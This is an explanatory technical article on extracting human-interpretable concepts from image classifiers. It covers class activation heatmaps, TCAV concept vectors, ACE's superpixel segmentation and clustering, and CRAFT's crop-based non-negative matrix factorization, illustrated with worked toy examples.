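# Extracting human-interpretable concepts from image regions in neural networks

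## What a concept is and how one is extracted

Concept extraction is a family of methods for explaining image classifiers. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph, outputs a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "police van", and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers usually work with classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The network computes the scores through a long chain of intermediate numbers, and nobody can tell why it made a prediction just by looking at those numbers.

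Concept extraction tries to turn some of a network's internal values into visual patterns that people recognise. For a police van, these might be a wheel, the lettering on the door or the asphalt under the van. Each such pattern is a concept that many images share. People see it as a set of example regions, and the network represents it as a direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions, in the space of its internal values.

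### From pixels to a class score

Most of the work concerns convolutional networks, which process an image in a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called activations, which are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low or zero elsewhere. This grid is called a channel, and all the channels of a layer together form its feature map. The activations of all channels at one position form a feature vector, which describes the patch of the image around that position.

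Many networks end with global average pooling followed by a linear layer. Pooling replaces each channel's grid with its average, which gives one feature vector for the whole image. The linear layer then computes a score for each class by multiplying each average by a weight specific to that class and adding up the products. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used these two steps to trace a score back to places in the image.

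Take a toy network whose last feature map has only four positions and three channels. (One of the networks that Zhou and colleagues built had a 14 × 14 grid and 1,024 channels.) Suppose the channels respond to stripes, grass and wheels, and the zebra class gives them the weights 3, 1 and −1. A photograph of a zebra in a field might produce these activations:

| Position | Stripes | Grass | Wheels | Weighted sum for "zebra" |
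|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The zebra score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 8. If the police van class has the weights −1, 0 and 4, its score is −2, so the network predicts a zebra.

The last column is a heatmap. Averaging first and then weighting gives the same total as weighting at each position and then averaging, so the score of 8 splits exactly into contributions from the four positions. Zhou and colleagues enlarged this small grid to the size of the photograph and overlaid it on the photograph. Other heatmap methods use gradients, or cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes, but they also produce a picture that is bright where the image mattered to the prediction.

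### Where the network looks and what it sees there

The top left quarter of the toy image contributed 12, more than any other quarter. Four units of stripes produced that 12, but twelve units of grass would have produced it too, because the weighted sum adds the channels together and keeps only the total. Researchers therefore say that a heatmap shows where a network looks but not what it sees there.

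The gap between locating influential pixels and explaining their influence matters most when the network is wrong. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network classified as a shovel. A heatmap marked the influential pixels but did not explain the mistake. The paper's concept method found two patterns, dirt and ski pants, both common in ImageNet's shovel pictures, where people in winter clothes clear their driveways. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar case, in which a network classified an ox as a dalmatian, and attributes more than half of the dalmatian score to a "spotted" concept. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) used such explanations to build images that a network would assign to a chosen class. They combined four crops into one picture, all taken from images that the network did not assign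 to that class. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, assigned the new picture to the class in 91.1% of cases.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ran a controlled test of how much people learn from heatmaps alone. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was correct. They then tested the networks on images without captions to determine whether each network relied on the picture or the words. Fifty people looked at heatmaps and judged which mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

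That was a small study of two gradient-based heatmap methods, and later evidence is more favorable to heatmaps. Fel and colleagues asked people to predict the answers of a biased husky-or-wolf classifier. People were right about 62% of the time with no explanation, 82% with Grad-CAM heatmaps, and 94% with concepts plus a heatmap for each concept. On a harder task, telling a kit fox from a red fox, neither kind of explanation helped. So heatmaps can be useful, and adding concepts seems to make them more useful in some settings.

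### Concept vectors from human-chosen examples

Kim and colleagues proposed a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter to the zebra class, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one of their experiments. Both sets go through the network up to a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations at that layer. The classifier defines a flat boundary through activation space, with the striped pictures on one side. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

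A concept is represented as a direction because channels in real networks rarely match concepts as neatly as the toy network's stripe channel does. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) recounts that some researchers found single channels that match nameable things, while others found random directions just as interpretable. One hypothesis is that networks hold more concepts than they have channels by letting directions overlap. A direction can represent a concept whether it sits in one channel or is spread across several. Using a direction assumes that a flat boundary can separate the concept from everything else. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes extensions for concepts that no flat boundary can separate.

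With a concept vector in hand, the analyst nudges the activations of a zebra photograph a little way along it and checks whether the zebra score goes up. Formally this is a directional derivative,

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the activations of image $x$ at the chosen layer, $h$ for the rest of the network up to the class score, and $v$ for the concept vector, scaled to length one. Suppose that in the toy network the vector for stripes came out as (0.8, 0.6, 0), leaning towards grass because many of the striped things stood on grass. A step of 0.1 along it takes the average feature vector from (2, 2, 0) to (2.08, 2.06, 0) and the zebra score from 8 to 8.3. The derivative is 3, which is positive.

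The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which this derivative is positive, meaning that the class score rises when the activations move along the concept vector. If that happens for 45 of 50 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. Only the sign matters, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. In the toy network the score could only be 0 or 1, because the final layer is linear and the derivative is therefore the same for every image. At earlier layers the derivative varies from image to image. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, prefer the last layer because the derivative is constant there.

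A set of random photographs also yields a vector, and a meaningless vector can score high by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. They rejected a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras at one layer. The concepts they kept included stripes for zebras and red for fire engines. They also kept a "female" concept for the apron class, which exposed a bias in the network.

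The check does not show that the vector represents what its label says. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained linear classifiers for 148 kinds of object on the activations of ResNet50, and these classified 81% of test images correctly on average. For each object, they then trained a second classifier whose positive examples were images the first had wrongly flagged as containing the object. Its training data included no examples of the object, but it still reached 74%. The vectors from the two classifiers were also more similar to each other (an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction) than the vectors for sink and toilet were (0.44). A vector labelled "horse" may therefore get much of its accuracy from whatever usually surrounds horses.

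### Why researchers wanted to drop the hand-chosen examples

TCAV tests only the concepts that a user has already chosen. This suits a doctor with a list of diagnostic signs, and Kim and colleagues used it to compare a network for diabetic eye disease with a specialist's criteria. It is much less suited to an open-ended search. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues point out that the possible concepts are unlimited and that people may fail to pick the right ones. In their basketball example, the most important concept for the class was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. An analyst who tested only the ball would have confirmed that it matters but missed the jerseys.

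Another obstacle is labour, since somebody has to think of several concepts for each class and collect pictures of every one, and ImageNet has a thousand classes. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, add that classifiers increasingly do work that demands more expertise than their users have, so users may not know which concepts are relevant or where to find accurate examples. They also mention confirmation bias. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers tend to scrutinise a concept that a method has found by itself, because it has no name and they have to work out what it is, but rarely question a vector that they have named in advance.

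### The common procedure

The automatic methods that followed, beginning with Ghorbani and colleagues' ACE, differ in nearly every detail but share an outline:

1. **Choose images.** Usually these are a few dozen to a few hundred images of one class. Fel and colleagues take the images that the network assigns to the class, right or wrong, since the aim is to explain the network and not the people who labelled the data.
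2. **Choose regions.** A segmentation algorithm cuts each image into irregular segments, or the method takes rectangular crops. Some methods skip the cutting and treat each position of the feature map as a region.
3. **Pass the regions through the network.** Each region becomes an input image of its own. Resizing may be necessary, and a segment also needs something to fill the space around it. The method records the activations at a chosen layer, often averaged into one feature vector per region.
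4. **Group the regions.** Regions with similar activations become examples of one concept, and the group supplies a concept vector.
5. **Score the groups.** Each concept gets an importance for the class, by the TCAV score or one of its later rivals.
6. **Show examples.** People see the handful of regions that fit each concept best, and put a name to it if they can.

The method depends heavily on the fourth step, which uses distance in activation space to measure visual similarity, although two regions can be close in that space without looking alike to a person. Ghorbani and colleagues cite earlier findings that such distances track human judgements of similarity fairly well, but they name the measure's reliability as the main limit on their method.

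Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the grouping methods all solve versions of one problem. Write the feature vectors of the regions as the rows of a table $A$. The method looks for a small set of concept vectors $V$ and a table of amounts $U$ such that

$$A \approx U V^{\top},$$

where each row of $U$ records how much of each concept one region contains. The methods differ in what they allow $U$ and $V$ to be. K-means clustering, which ACE uses, puts every region in exactly one group. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) lets a region be a sum of several concepts, provided that no amount and no entry of a concept vector is negative. Take a region that is half zebra and half field, with the feature vector (2, 2, 0). NMF can write it as two parts stripes and two parts grass, while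 k-means has to file it under one heading.

### Three requirements for a concept

The field has no agreed formal definition of what makes a group of regions a good concept. Ghorbani and colleagues proposed three requirements as a starting point. The first is meaningfulness, which requires that an example of the concept mean something on its own and that different people interpret it in much the same way. A patch of zebra skin meets this requirement, unlike a single pixel. The second is coherence, which requires that the examples look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts. The third is importance, which requires that the concept be necessary for the network to predict the class correctly.

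People can judge meaningfulness and coherence by looking at the pictures, but not importance, which depends on the network. For example, asphalt appears in almost every photograph of the police van class, its segments form a tight group, and anyone can name it, yet Ghorbani and colleagues found that it was not important to the prediction.

In the toy network, the police van class gives the grass channel a weight of 0. Photographs of vans parked on grass would still supply many grassy regions with nearly identical feature vectors, and the grouping step would return them as a concept. Moving the activations along that concept's vector, (0, 1, 0), would not change the van score. A network's layers carry information for all of its classes, and the grouping step finds whatever recurs in the activations, whether or not the class being explained uses it.

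Explanations therefore need to be faithful as well as clear. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, whether or not people find it clear. A common check is concept deletion, which removes concepts in order of importance and records how far the network's score or accuracy falls.

The two standards can conflict. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a network's predictions from its concepts alone, the rebuilt predictions matched the originals more closely as the number of concepts per class rose from 5 towards 50. But Bianchi and colleagues warn that asking for many concepts tends to make them noisier and less coherent, so a person has more groups to look at and each is harder to understand.

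## Cutting images into segments (ACE)

Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) carries out all six steps of this procedure without hand-chosen examples. It takes 50 images of a class and returns a ranked list of concepts, each shown as a set of image segments. *Automating interpretability* (Ghorbani, Kim and Wexler, 2019) described an early version called DTCAV. The version published later that year was renamed ACE and kept most of the settings.

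The initial segmentation limits which concepts ACE can find, because even good clustering cannot recover a pattern that no segment isolates.

### K-means and SLIC

ACE cuts images into segments with SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), an adaptation of K-means. It then groups the segments with ordinary K-means.

K-means sorts points into $k$ groups, where the user chooses $k$. It begins with $k$ centres, often picked at random. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the centres stop moving. No round ever increases the total squared distance between the points and their centres,

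$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in G_j} \lVert x - c_j \rVert^2,$$

where $G_j$ is the set of points in group $j$ and $c_j$ is its centre. The result can depend on where the centres started. K-means also returns $k$ groups whether or not the points form $k$ natural clumps.

Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, adapted this idea to pixels. They treat each pixel as a point with five coordinates. Three give its colour in CIELAB, a colour system in which distances roughly match how different two colours look, and two give its position. The algorithm has four steps:

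1. SLIC places $k$ centres on a regular grid with a spacing of $S = \sqrt{N/k}$ pixels, where $N$ is the number of pixels in the image. It then shifts each centre to the spot in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood where the image changes least, so that no centre starts on an edge.
2. It compares each centre with the pixels in a square of 2$S$ × 2$S$ around it, and assigns every pixel to the closest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, then returns to step 2. Ten rounds are enough for most images.
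4. It reassigns stray pixels that have become cut off from the rest of their group to a nearby segment.

"Closest" in step 2 combines colour and position:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}.$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance in pixels, and the compactness setting $m$ controls how much position counts.

Suppose an image has 300 × 300 pixels and $k$ is 50, so $S$ is about 42. One pixel lies 20 pixels from a centre with a quite different colour ($d_c$ = 25) and 35 pixels from a second centre with a similar colour ($d_c$ = 5). With $m$ at its default of 10, $D$ is about 25 for the first centre and 10 for the second, so the pixel joins the second. With $m$ at 40, $D$ is about 31 for the first and 33 for the second, so the pixel joins the first. Raising $m$ therefore makes the segments less ragged and more like neat blocks, but they cut across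 more of the edges in the picture.

The small search square makes SLIC fast. Ordinary K-means compares every pixel with every centre, but SLIC usually compares a pixel with fewer than eight. In tests by Achanta and colleagues, SLIC took 0.36 seconds to segment a 320 × 240 image, while the other algorithms they timed took between 1.1 and 178 seconds. With about 500 superpixels per image, 82% of the boundaries that people had drawn by hand lay within two pixels of a SLIC boundary, close to the best competitor's 84%.

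### Segment size and the three resolutions

The number-of-segments setting is $k$. SLIC returns roughly that many segments of roughly equal size, so $k$ also determines how large a piece of the image each segment covers. ACE runs SLIC three times on every image, with $k$ at 15, 50 and 80. For an image of 300 × 300 pixels, the formulas above give these sizes:

| Number of segments | Average size in pixels | Grid spacing $S$ | Average share of the image | Largest possible share |
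|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6,000 | 77 | 6.7% | 27% |
| 50 | 1,800 | 42 | 2% | 8% |
| 80 | 1,125 | 34 | 1.3% | 5% |

The last column follows from the search square. Apart from a few stray pixels added by the clean-up in step 4, a segment can only contain pixels inside the square around its centre, which has an area of 4$S^2$, or four times the average segment. So an object that fills half the picture, such as a police van photographed from close up, always reaches the network as several segments, even at the coarsest setting.

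ACE's segments are also much larger than the ones in Achanta and colleagues' boundary test. With 500 superpixels, each covers about 0.2% of the image. A segment covering 2% or 7% has many more chances to straddle the edge of an object, so the good boundary scores are weak evidence that ACE's segments follow object edges.

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted segments of several sizes because concepts differ in scale. A colour or texture fits in a small segment, while a wheel or a face may need a large one, and the same object can be near the camera in one photograph and far away in another. In one example, ACE put two car windows into the same concept although one was twice as big as the other.

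Running SLIC three times can produce nearly the same segment more than once. ACE removes these duplicates using Jaccard similarity, the area two segments share divided by the total area they cover together. If an average segment from the finest setting lies wholly inside an average one from the middle setting, their similarity is 1,125 / 1,800, or 0.63, compared with only 0.19 if it lies inside an average segment from the coarsest setting. The check therefore mostly affects the two finer settings, and one patch of zebra skin can still enter the pool both as a large segment and as several small ones.

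### From segments to clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, and explained 100 of its 1,000 classes, chosen at random. They considered 50 images per class sufficient because the typical concepts of a class appear in many of its images. A reviewer of their paper asked whether that depends on the dataset. It may well, since ImageNet photographs of one class tend to have similar settings. A rarer concept could easily be missing from 50 images.

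The network accepts only rectangular images of a fixed size, so ACE enlarges each segment to that size and fills the space around its irregular outline with grey. The grey has a pixel value of 117, which the network's preprocessing converts to zero. Enlarging the segments makes small and large wheels more similar as inputs, but both the grey and the stretching can distort the network's response.

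ACE then records each segment's activations at mixed_8, one of the later layers of Inception-V3, and sorts the segments into 25 clusters with K-means. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two algorithms that do not need the number of clusters in advance. One of them, affinity propagation, typically produced 30 to 70 clusters per class, which they then had to merge. They got their best results from K-means followed by a trimming step.

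The choice of 25 concepts per class does not follow from the method, and later users chose other numbers. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, used ACE's segmentation and clustering in their own method, CONE-SHAP, but chose 20 concepts because an object usually has no more than 20 meaningful ones. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) describes an interactive tool that defaults to 10. Both kept ACE's three segment counts.

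| Work | Segments per image | Layer | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | 15, 50 and 80 | mixed_8 | 25 |
| Li and colleagues | 15, 50 and 80 | average pooling | 20 |
| *ConceptExplainer* | 15, 50 and 80 | mixed4c | 10 |

The layer varies too. The code that Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) released as *ACE* includes an example command for the zebra class, which uses the layer mixed4c of GoogleNet, an older relative of Inception-V3. Anyone who runs the example unchanged is therefore explaining a different network at a different layer from the one in the paper. "ACE" in a later comparison can mean any of these configurations, so ACE results in two papers may come from different ones.

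### Trimming and filtering

The three resolutions give 15 + 50 + 80 = 145 segments per image. Fifty images therefore give about 7,250 segments before ACE removes duplicates, depending on how many segments SLIC returns. Spread over 25 clusters, that is an average of 290 segments each. ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to the centre of each cluster, so it keeps at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 segments and discards about six in every seven.

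Trimming each cluster removes some of the badly cut segments. In the toy network with channels for stripes, grass and wheels, suppose K-means has placed one centre at (3.5, 0.5, 0), among the striped segments, and another at (0, 3.5, 0), among the grassy ones. A segment that straddles the zebra's belly and the field might have the feature vector (2, 2, 0). It lies 2.1 from the striped centre and 2.5 from the grassy one, so K-means assigns it to the striped cluster. But a segment of pure zebra skin at (4, 0, 0) lies only 0.7 from the striped centre. If the cluster has 40 segments that close to the centre, trimming removes the mixed segment.

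This makes the concepts cleaner but hides how varied the clusters were. The 40 segments kept from a cluster of 290 are its most typical members, so a person who looks only at them learns little about the other 250.

Some clusters come from an oddity in a few photographs, such as a human face in one zebra picture. ACE therefore drops a cluster unless it passes at least one of three tests:

- Its segments come from more than half of the images. The ball in the basketball class passes this way, since most pictures contain one ball and the cluster is widespread but small.
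- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the images, and there are more than 50 of them. Hands are an example, because they appear repeatedly in some of the basketball pictures and not at all in others.
- It has more than 100 segments, even if they come from few images. A crowd of spectators is rare, but it fills so much of a picture that SLIC cuts it into many segments.

The early version of the paper set the two size limits at 40 and 80 and required the third kind of cluster to contain segments from more than a tenth of the images.

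Ghorbani and colleagues describe the trimming before these tests, but that order cannot work if taken literally, because a cluster trimmed to 40 segments can never have more than 50 or 100. Clusters could pass only the first test, and ACE would always discard the hands and the crowd, which the researchers give as examples of concepts worth keeping. The size limits make sense only if they apply to the full clusters and the trimming happens afterwards. The method in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) follows this reading, keeping clusters of more than 50 segments and citing Ghorbani and colleagues for the rule.

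The limits are lenient when applied to full clusters. Clusters average 290 segments, so only those well below average size have fewer than 100, and even those are kept if their segments come from enough images. The filter removes chance groupings but keeps common backgrounds such as asphalt and sky.

### Scoring the concepts

ACE uses TCAV to measure each concept's importance, with the segments of each surviving cluster replacing hand-collected examples. It computes the TCAV score on images of the class that were not used to find the concepts. The example command in the released code repeats this with 40 sets of random images, and the instructions recommend more than 20. Ghorbani and colleagues mark concepts that fail TCAV's check against random images as unimportant.

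The scores showed that the network relied on an object's surroundings in several cases. For the European gallinule, a water bird, the grass in the background scored 0.73 and parts of the bird only 0.46. The reef behind a lionfish was also important for the lionfish class. In other classes, the network gave more weight to an unexpected part of the object. For example, the lights of a carousel were more indicative of the class than its seats.

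In the basketball class, players' jerseys ranked above the ball, and the wooden floor also scored high. A high TCAV score does not show that jerseys are enough to produce the prediction, so Ghorbani and colleagues tested this by pasting segments of important concepts together in random arrangements. The network classified images made of jersey segments as basketball, although they showed no game. It could easily have learned this association from its training data, since nearly all of the training images the researchers checked contained jerseys.

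### What people saw in the segments

Ghorbani and colleagues ran two studies with 30 participants each to find out whether the concepts were clear to people. The first tested coherence by asking participants to find the intruder among six images, five of which came from the same concept. Fifteen questions used concepts from ACE and 15 used concepts from Broden, a dataset of hand-labelled objects, parts and textures. Participants answered 99% of the ACE questions correctly and 97% of the Broden ones.

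Those figures amount to 14.9 and 14.6 right answers out of 15, a difference of about a third of a question. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have shown either set to be better. It shows that ACE's concepts were coherent enough for people to spot the segment that didn't belong almost every time. The task was made easier because ACE had already trimmed each cluster to its most typical segments.

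The second study tested whether people found the concepts meaningful. Participants saw four segments of one concept next to four random segments from images of the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They then described their choice in one word. An average of 56% used the most common word for a concept, and 77% used one of the two most common. On average, two participants gave the same answer on only 5.8 of the 15 questions.

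People were nearly perfect at telling that the segments of a concept belonged together, but they often disagreed about what the segments had in common, even when near-synonyms such as "bike" and "motorbike" counted as the same answer. ACE's concepts therefore only partly met the requirement of meaningfulness.

Ghorbani and colleagues found some concepts that made little sense to people. These were rare, and none was among the five most important concepts for any of the 100 classes. The researchers could not tell whether the method had failed in these cases or the network treats some things as similar that people do not.

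### Why ACE uses cheap superpixels

Semantic segmentation is an alternative to SLIC that assigns every pixel to a category such as "person" or "road", so it tends to cut along the edges of real objects. Ghorbani and colleagues did not use it for two reasons. The best semantic segmentation methods were neural networks that needed much more computation, which matters when ACE has to process 50 images for each class. Most of them also could not segment the same image at several resolutions, which ACE needs in order to find both a texture and the object that has it. SLIC can segment an image at any resolution with little computation.

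They acknowledged that this makes the segments worse. Some mean nothing on their own, and others contain several objects or textures. SLIC uses only colour and position, so it puts a boundary where the colour changes, even in the middle of an object, and may miss the edge of an object that matches its background. A reviewer of the published paper objected that segmentation algorithms can "extract garbage", and that nobody can debug a network with bad concepts.

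ACE handles bad segments by producing far more segments than it needs and discarding most of them. This works for bad segments that resemble no others, since they end up far from every cluster centre or in clusters too small to pass the filter. It works less well when SLIC makes the same mistake in many images. For example, if SLIC regularly produces segments that contain a strip of both jersey and shorts where the two meet, those segments will have similar activations in the network and may form their own cluster.

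Discarding segments also cannot recover one that SLIC never produced. Li and colleagues point out that objects take up different proportions of an image, so a poorly chosen superpixel size can keep a meaningful concept from being discovered. In their example, also a basketball picture, the segmentation splits a single jersey into two parts. To address this, they segmented at three sizes with the same settings as ACE. This makes it more likely that some segment fits but does not guarantee it, because a jersey that covers a third of a picture is too large for any of the three sizes.

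Segments can also be too large to isolate small details. At the finest setting, the segment centres start about 34 pixels apart in a 300 × 300 image, so a detail only 10 pixels wide, such as an animal's eye, will usually share its segment with its surroundings. Using more segments would help with eyes, but it would also cut wheels and faces into more pieces and give K-means more fragments to cluster. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested tuning the segmentation to each class, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street, but left that to future work.

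## Cutting images into rectangular crops (CRAFT)

In CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization), the method behind the shovel example above, Fel and colleagues cut each image into squares of one fixed size instead of using a segmentation algorithm, then enlarge each square to the network's input size. They also replace K-means with NMF, which lets one region contain several concepts. Square crops require this because they ignore the outlines of objects and so usually contain more than one thing.

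### Crops in place of segments

Fel and colleagues object to segments mainly because the network may respond to the grey that ACE puts around them. A crop is already rectangular, so it needs no grey fill.

Most modern networks have also been trained on enlarged crops. Fel and colleagues mention the training techniques RandAugment, mixup and CutMix, but these are not quite the right examples, since mixup blends two images and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) gives a more direct reason, because the networks it examines were trained on random crops resized to full size. Such crops usually cover between 8% and 100% of an image. A 64-pixel crop of a 224-pixel image covers 8.2%, so it is about as small as the smallest training crops. The argument is weaker for smaller crops, and it fails for a network trained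 without cropping.

A rectangular crop cannot follow an object's outline, so a square around a zebra's leg also contains the grass behind it, whereas a good segment would contain only the leg. ACE is meant to discard such mixed regions. CRAFT keeps them because Fel and colleagues were worried about how much information ACE loses by discarding outliers, and they rely on the factorization to separate the leg from the grass.

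### From crops to concepts

CRAFT starts with the images that the network assigns to a class, since using only correctly classified ones would hide the network's mistakes. The fitting function in the original code release takes a set of images, so the user has to make this selection. Fel and colleagues recommend in the release's instructions using at least 500 images of a class, ten times as many as ACE used.

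The enlarged crops go through the network up to a chosen layer. In a convolutional network, Fel and colleagues average the feature map over all positions, so each crop supplies one feature vector. These vectors form the rows of a table $A$, which has 2,048 columns if they come from the last feature map of ResNet50. NMF then solves

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert_F^2.$$

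$W$ contains the concept vectors (called $V$ in the earlier general formula), $U$ contains the amount of each concept in each crop, and the expression adds up the squared errors over the whole table. The user chooses the number of concepts. CRAFT shows people each concept by displaying the crops with the largest amounts of it.

The method requires non-negative activations. Many convolutional networks meet this condition because they replace negative values with zero (an operation called ReLU). Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, can have negative activations, so *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* uses a variant called semi-NMF for them, in which the amounts must still be non-negative but the concept vectors may have negative entries.

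A small case shows how NMF differs from K-means. Take a layer with two channels, one for stripes and one for grass, and three crops that show zebra skin, a field, and a zebra's leg standing in grass:

| Crop | Feature vector | NMF: amount of (4, 0) | NMF: amount of (0, 3) | K-means group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra skin | (4, 0) | 1 | 0 | A |
| Field | (0, 3) | 0 | 1 | B |
| Leg in grass | (4, 3) | 1 | 1 | A |

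With two concepts, NMF rebuilds all three crops exactly, writing the third as the sum of the other two. K-means with two groups has to put the third crop in one of them. That crop lies 3 units from the zebra skin and 4 from the field, so the best grouping puts it with the skin. That group's centre moves to (4, 1.5), so the "stripes" concept now includes grass. If K-means starts with its centres on the first and third crops, it converges to a worse grouping that puts the third crop with the field. With three groups, K-means would fit the data exactly, but it would return "stripes on grass" as a separate concept.

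NMF did well here partly because the data included a crop of pure stripes and a crop of pure grass. Suppose the purest crops had been (4, 1) and (1, 3), and the third (5, 4). NMF could then use either the first two crops or (1, 0) and (0, 1) as concept vectors. Both choices rebuild the data exactly, and the formula doesn't favour the second, which separates stripes from grass. The choice of regions therefore still matters, because if the crops are so large that stripes never appear without grass, the factorization may not separate them.

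Finding the best factorization is also computationally hard in general. Solvers alternate between improving $U$ with $W$ fixed and improving $W$ with $U$ fixed. Each step is easy, but the process can stop at a local optimum, and another run may stop at a different one.

### Describing a new image

Once the concept vectors are known, CRAFT can describe any other image, including a whole photograph, by finding its amounts $u$:

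$$\min_{u \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g(x) - u W^{\top} \rVert^2,$$

where $g(x)$ is the image's feature vector. This problem is known as non-negative least squares. With the concept vectors (4, 0) and (0, 3), an image at (2, 3) contains 0.5 of the stripes concept and 1 of the grass concept. If the layer had a third channel for wheels and the image were at (2, 3, 2), the amounts would stay the same. The wheels would be left over as error, since neither concept vector includes any.

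Such errors matter if the network uses the missing information. NMF gives errors in every channel equal weight, but a class score depends on some channels more than others. In the toy network from the first section, the police van class gives grass a weight of 0 and wheels a weight of 4. Losing half a unit of grass leaves the van score unchanged, while losing half a unit of wheels lowers it by 2.

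Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *FACE*, using ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet50. They took images that the network classified correctly, replaced the activations with the ones CRAFT had rebuilt from its concepts, and let the network finish its computation. Accuracy for the class "Train" fell from 100% to 40%. Their method, also called FACE, adds a penalty to the NMF formula that grows as the rebuilt activations change the network's predictions. It kept accuracy at 100% for every class in the comparison. The penalty can also change which concept ranks as most important. For rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first and FACE ranked the fur first. Both rankings look sensible, and a person could not have chosen between them by looking at the crops.

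### The crops in the released code

Fel and colleagues describe their crops as random, but runs of the released code suggest they follow a fixed grid. The user sets one crop size for the whole run. The documentation for Xplique, the library that contains the maintained version of CRAFT, lists defaults of 64 pixels and 20 concepts and includes an example with 80 pixels and 10 concepts.

For a university course, Poeta (2024), in *Lab 5 Concept-based Explainable AI*, ran this code on 300 rabbit photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, with 80-pixel crops. The code produced 2,700 crops, exactly nine per photograph, though the course text also calls them random.

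Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, follow CRAFT in starting each crop about 80% of a crop's width after the previous one. For 80-pixel crops, the step is 64 pixels. In a 256-pixel image, crops can start at pixels 0, 64 and 128, but one starting at 192 would run past the edge. This gives a three-by-three grid of nine crops, as in Poeta's run. For 64-pixel crops of a 224-pixel image, the step is 51 pixels and there are 16 crops, the same number that *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* uses. Bhusal and colleagues also cut their crops with a sliding 64-pixel window.

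A grid gives every run the same crops, so any difference between two runs with the same settings comes from the factorization. But it can miss the same part of every photograph. If the grid in Poeta's run starts in the top left corner, as sliding windows normally do, its last crops end at pixel 208. A strip 48 pixels wide along the right and bottom edges, or 34% of each photograph, then never reaches the network. That is enough to miss a concept that tends to appear near the bottom, such as the ground under an animal. With 64-pixel crops of a 224-pixel image, the strip is only 7 pixels wide, or about 6% of the image.

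### What a crop can contain

The size of the crops limits which objects the network ever sees whole. Suppose the crops really were random, 96 pixels wide, and came from an image of 224 × 224 pixels. A crop could start at any of 129 positions from left to right (224 − 96 + 1) and any of 129 from top to bottom. For an object 64 pixels wide and 64 high that is well away from the border, only 33 starting positions in each direction (96 − 64 + 1) put the whole object inside the crop. The chance is therefore

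$$\left(\frac{33}{129}\right)^2 \approx 6.5\%.$$

The same calculation for other sizes shows a trade-off:

| Width of a square object | Chance that a random 96-pixel crop contains all of it | Share of the crop that it fills |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 39% | 3% |
| 32 pixels | 25% | 11% |
| 64 pixels | 6.5% | 44% |
| 90 pixels | 0.3% | 88% |
| More than 96 pixels | 0% | – |

A small object often fits inside a crop but fills little of it, so averaging activations over positions mixes the object's activations with many from its surroundings. An object that nearly fills a crop dominates the average, but very few crops contain all of it.

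Each crop's low chance of containing a whole object matters less when there are many crops. Ten random crops from each of 500 images would give about 330 views of a whole 64-pixel object, if every image contained one. Partial views can also be enough, since half a wheel may activate the network's wheel channels and a texture such as stripes doesn't need to be seen whole. But no number of crops will show the network a whole object that is wider than the crop.

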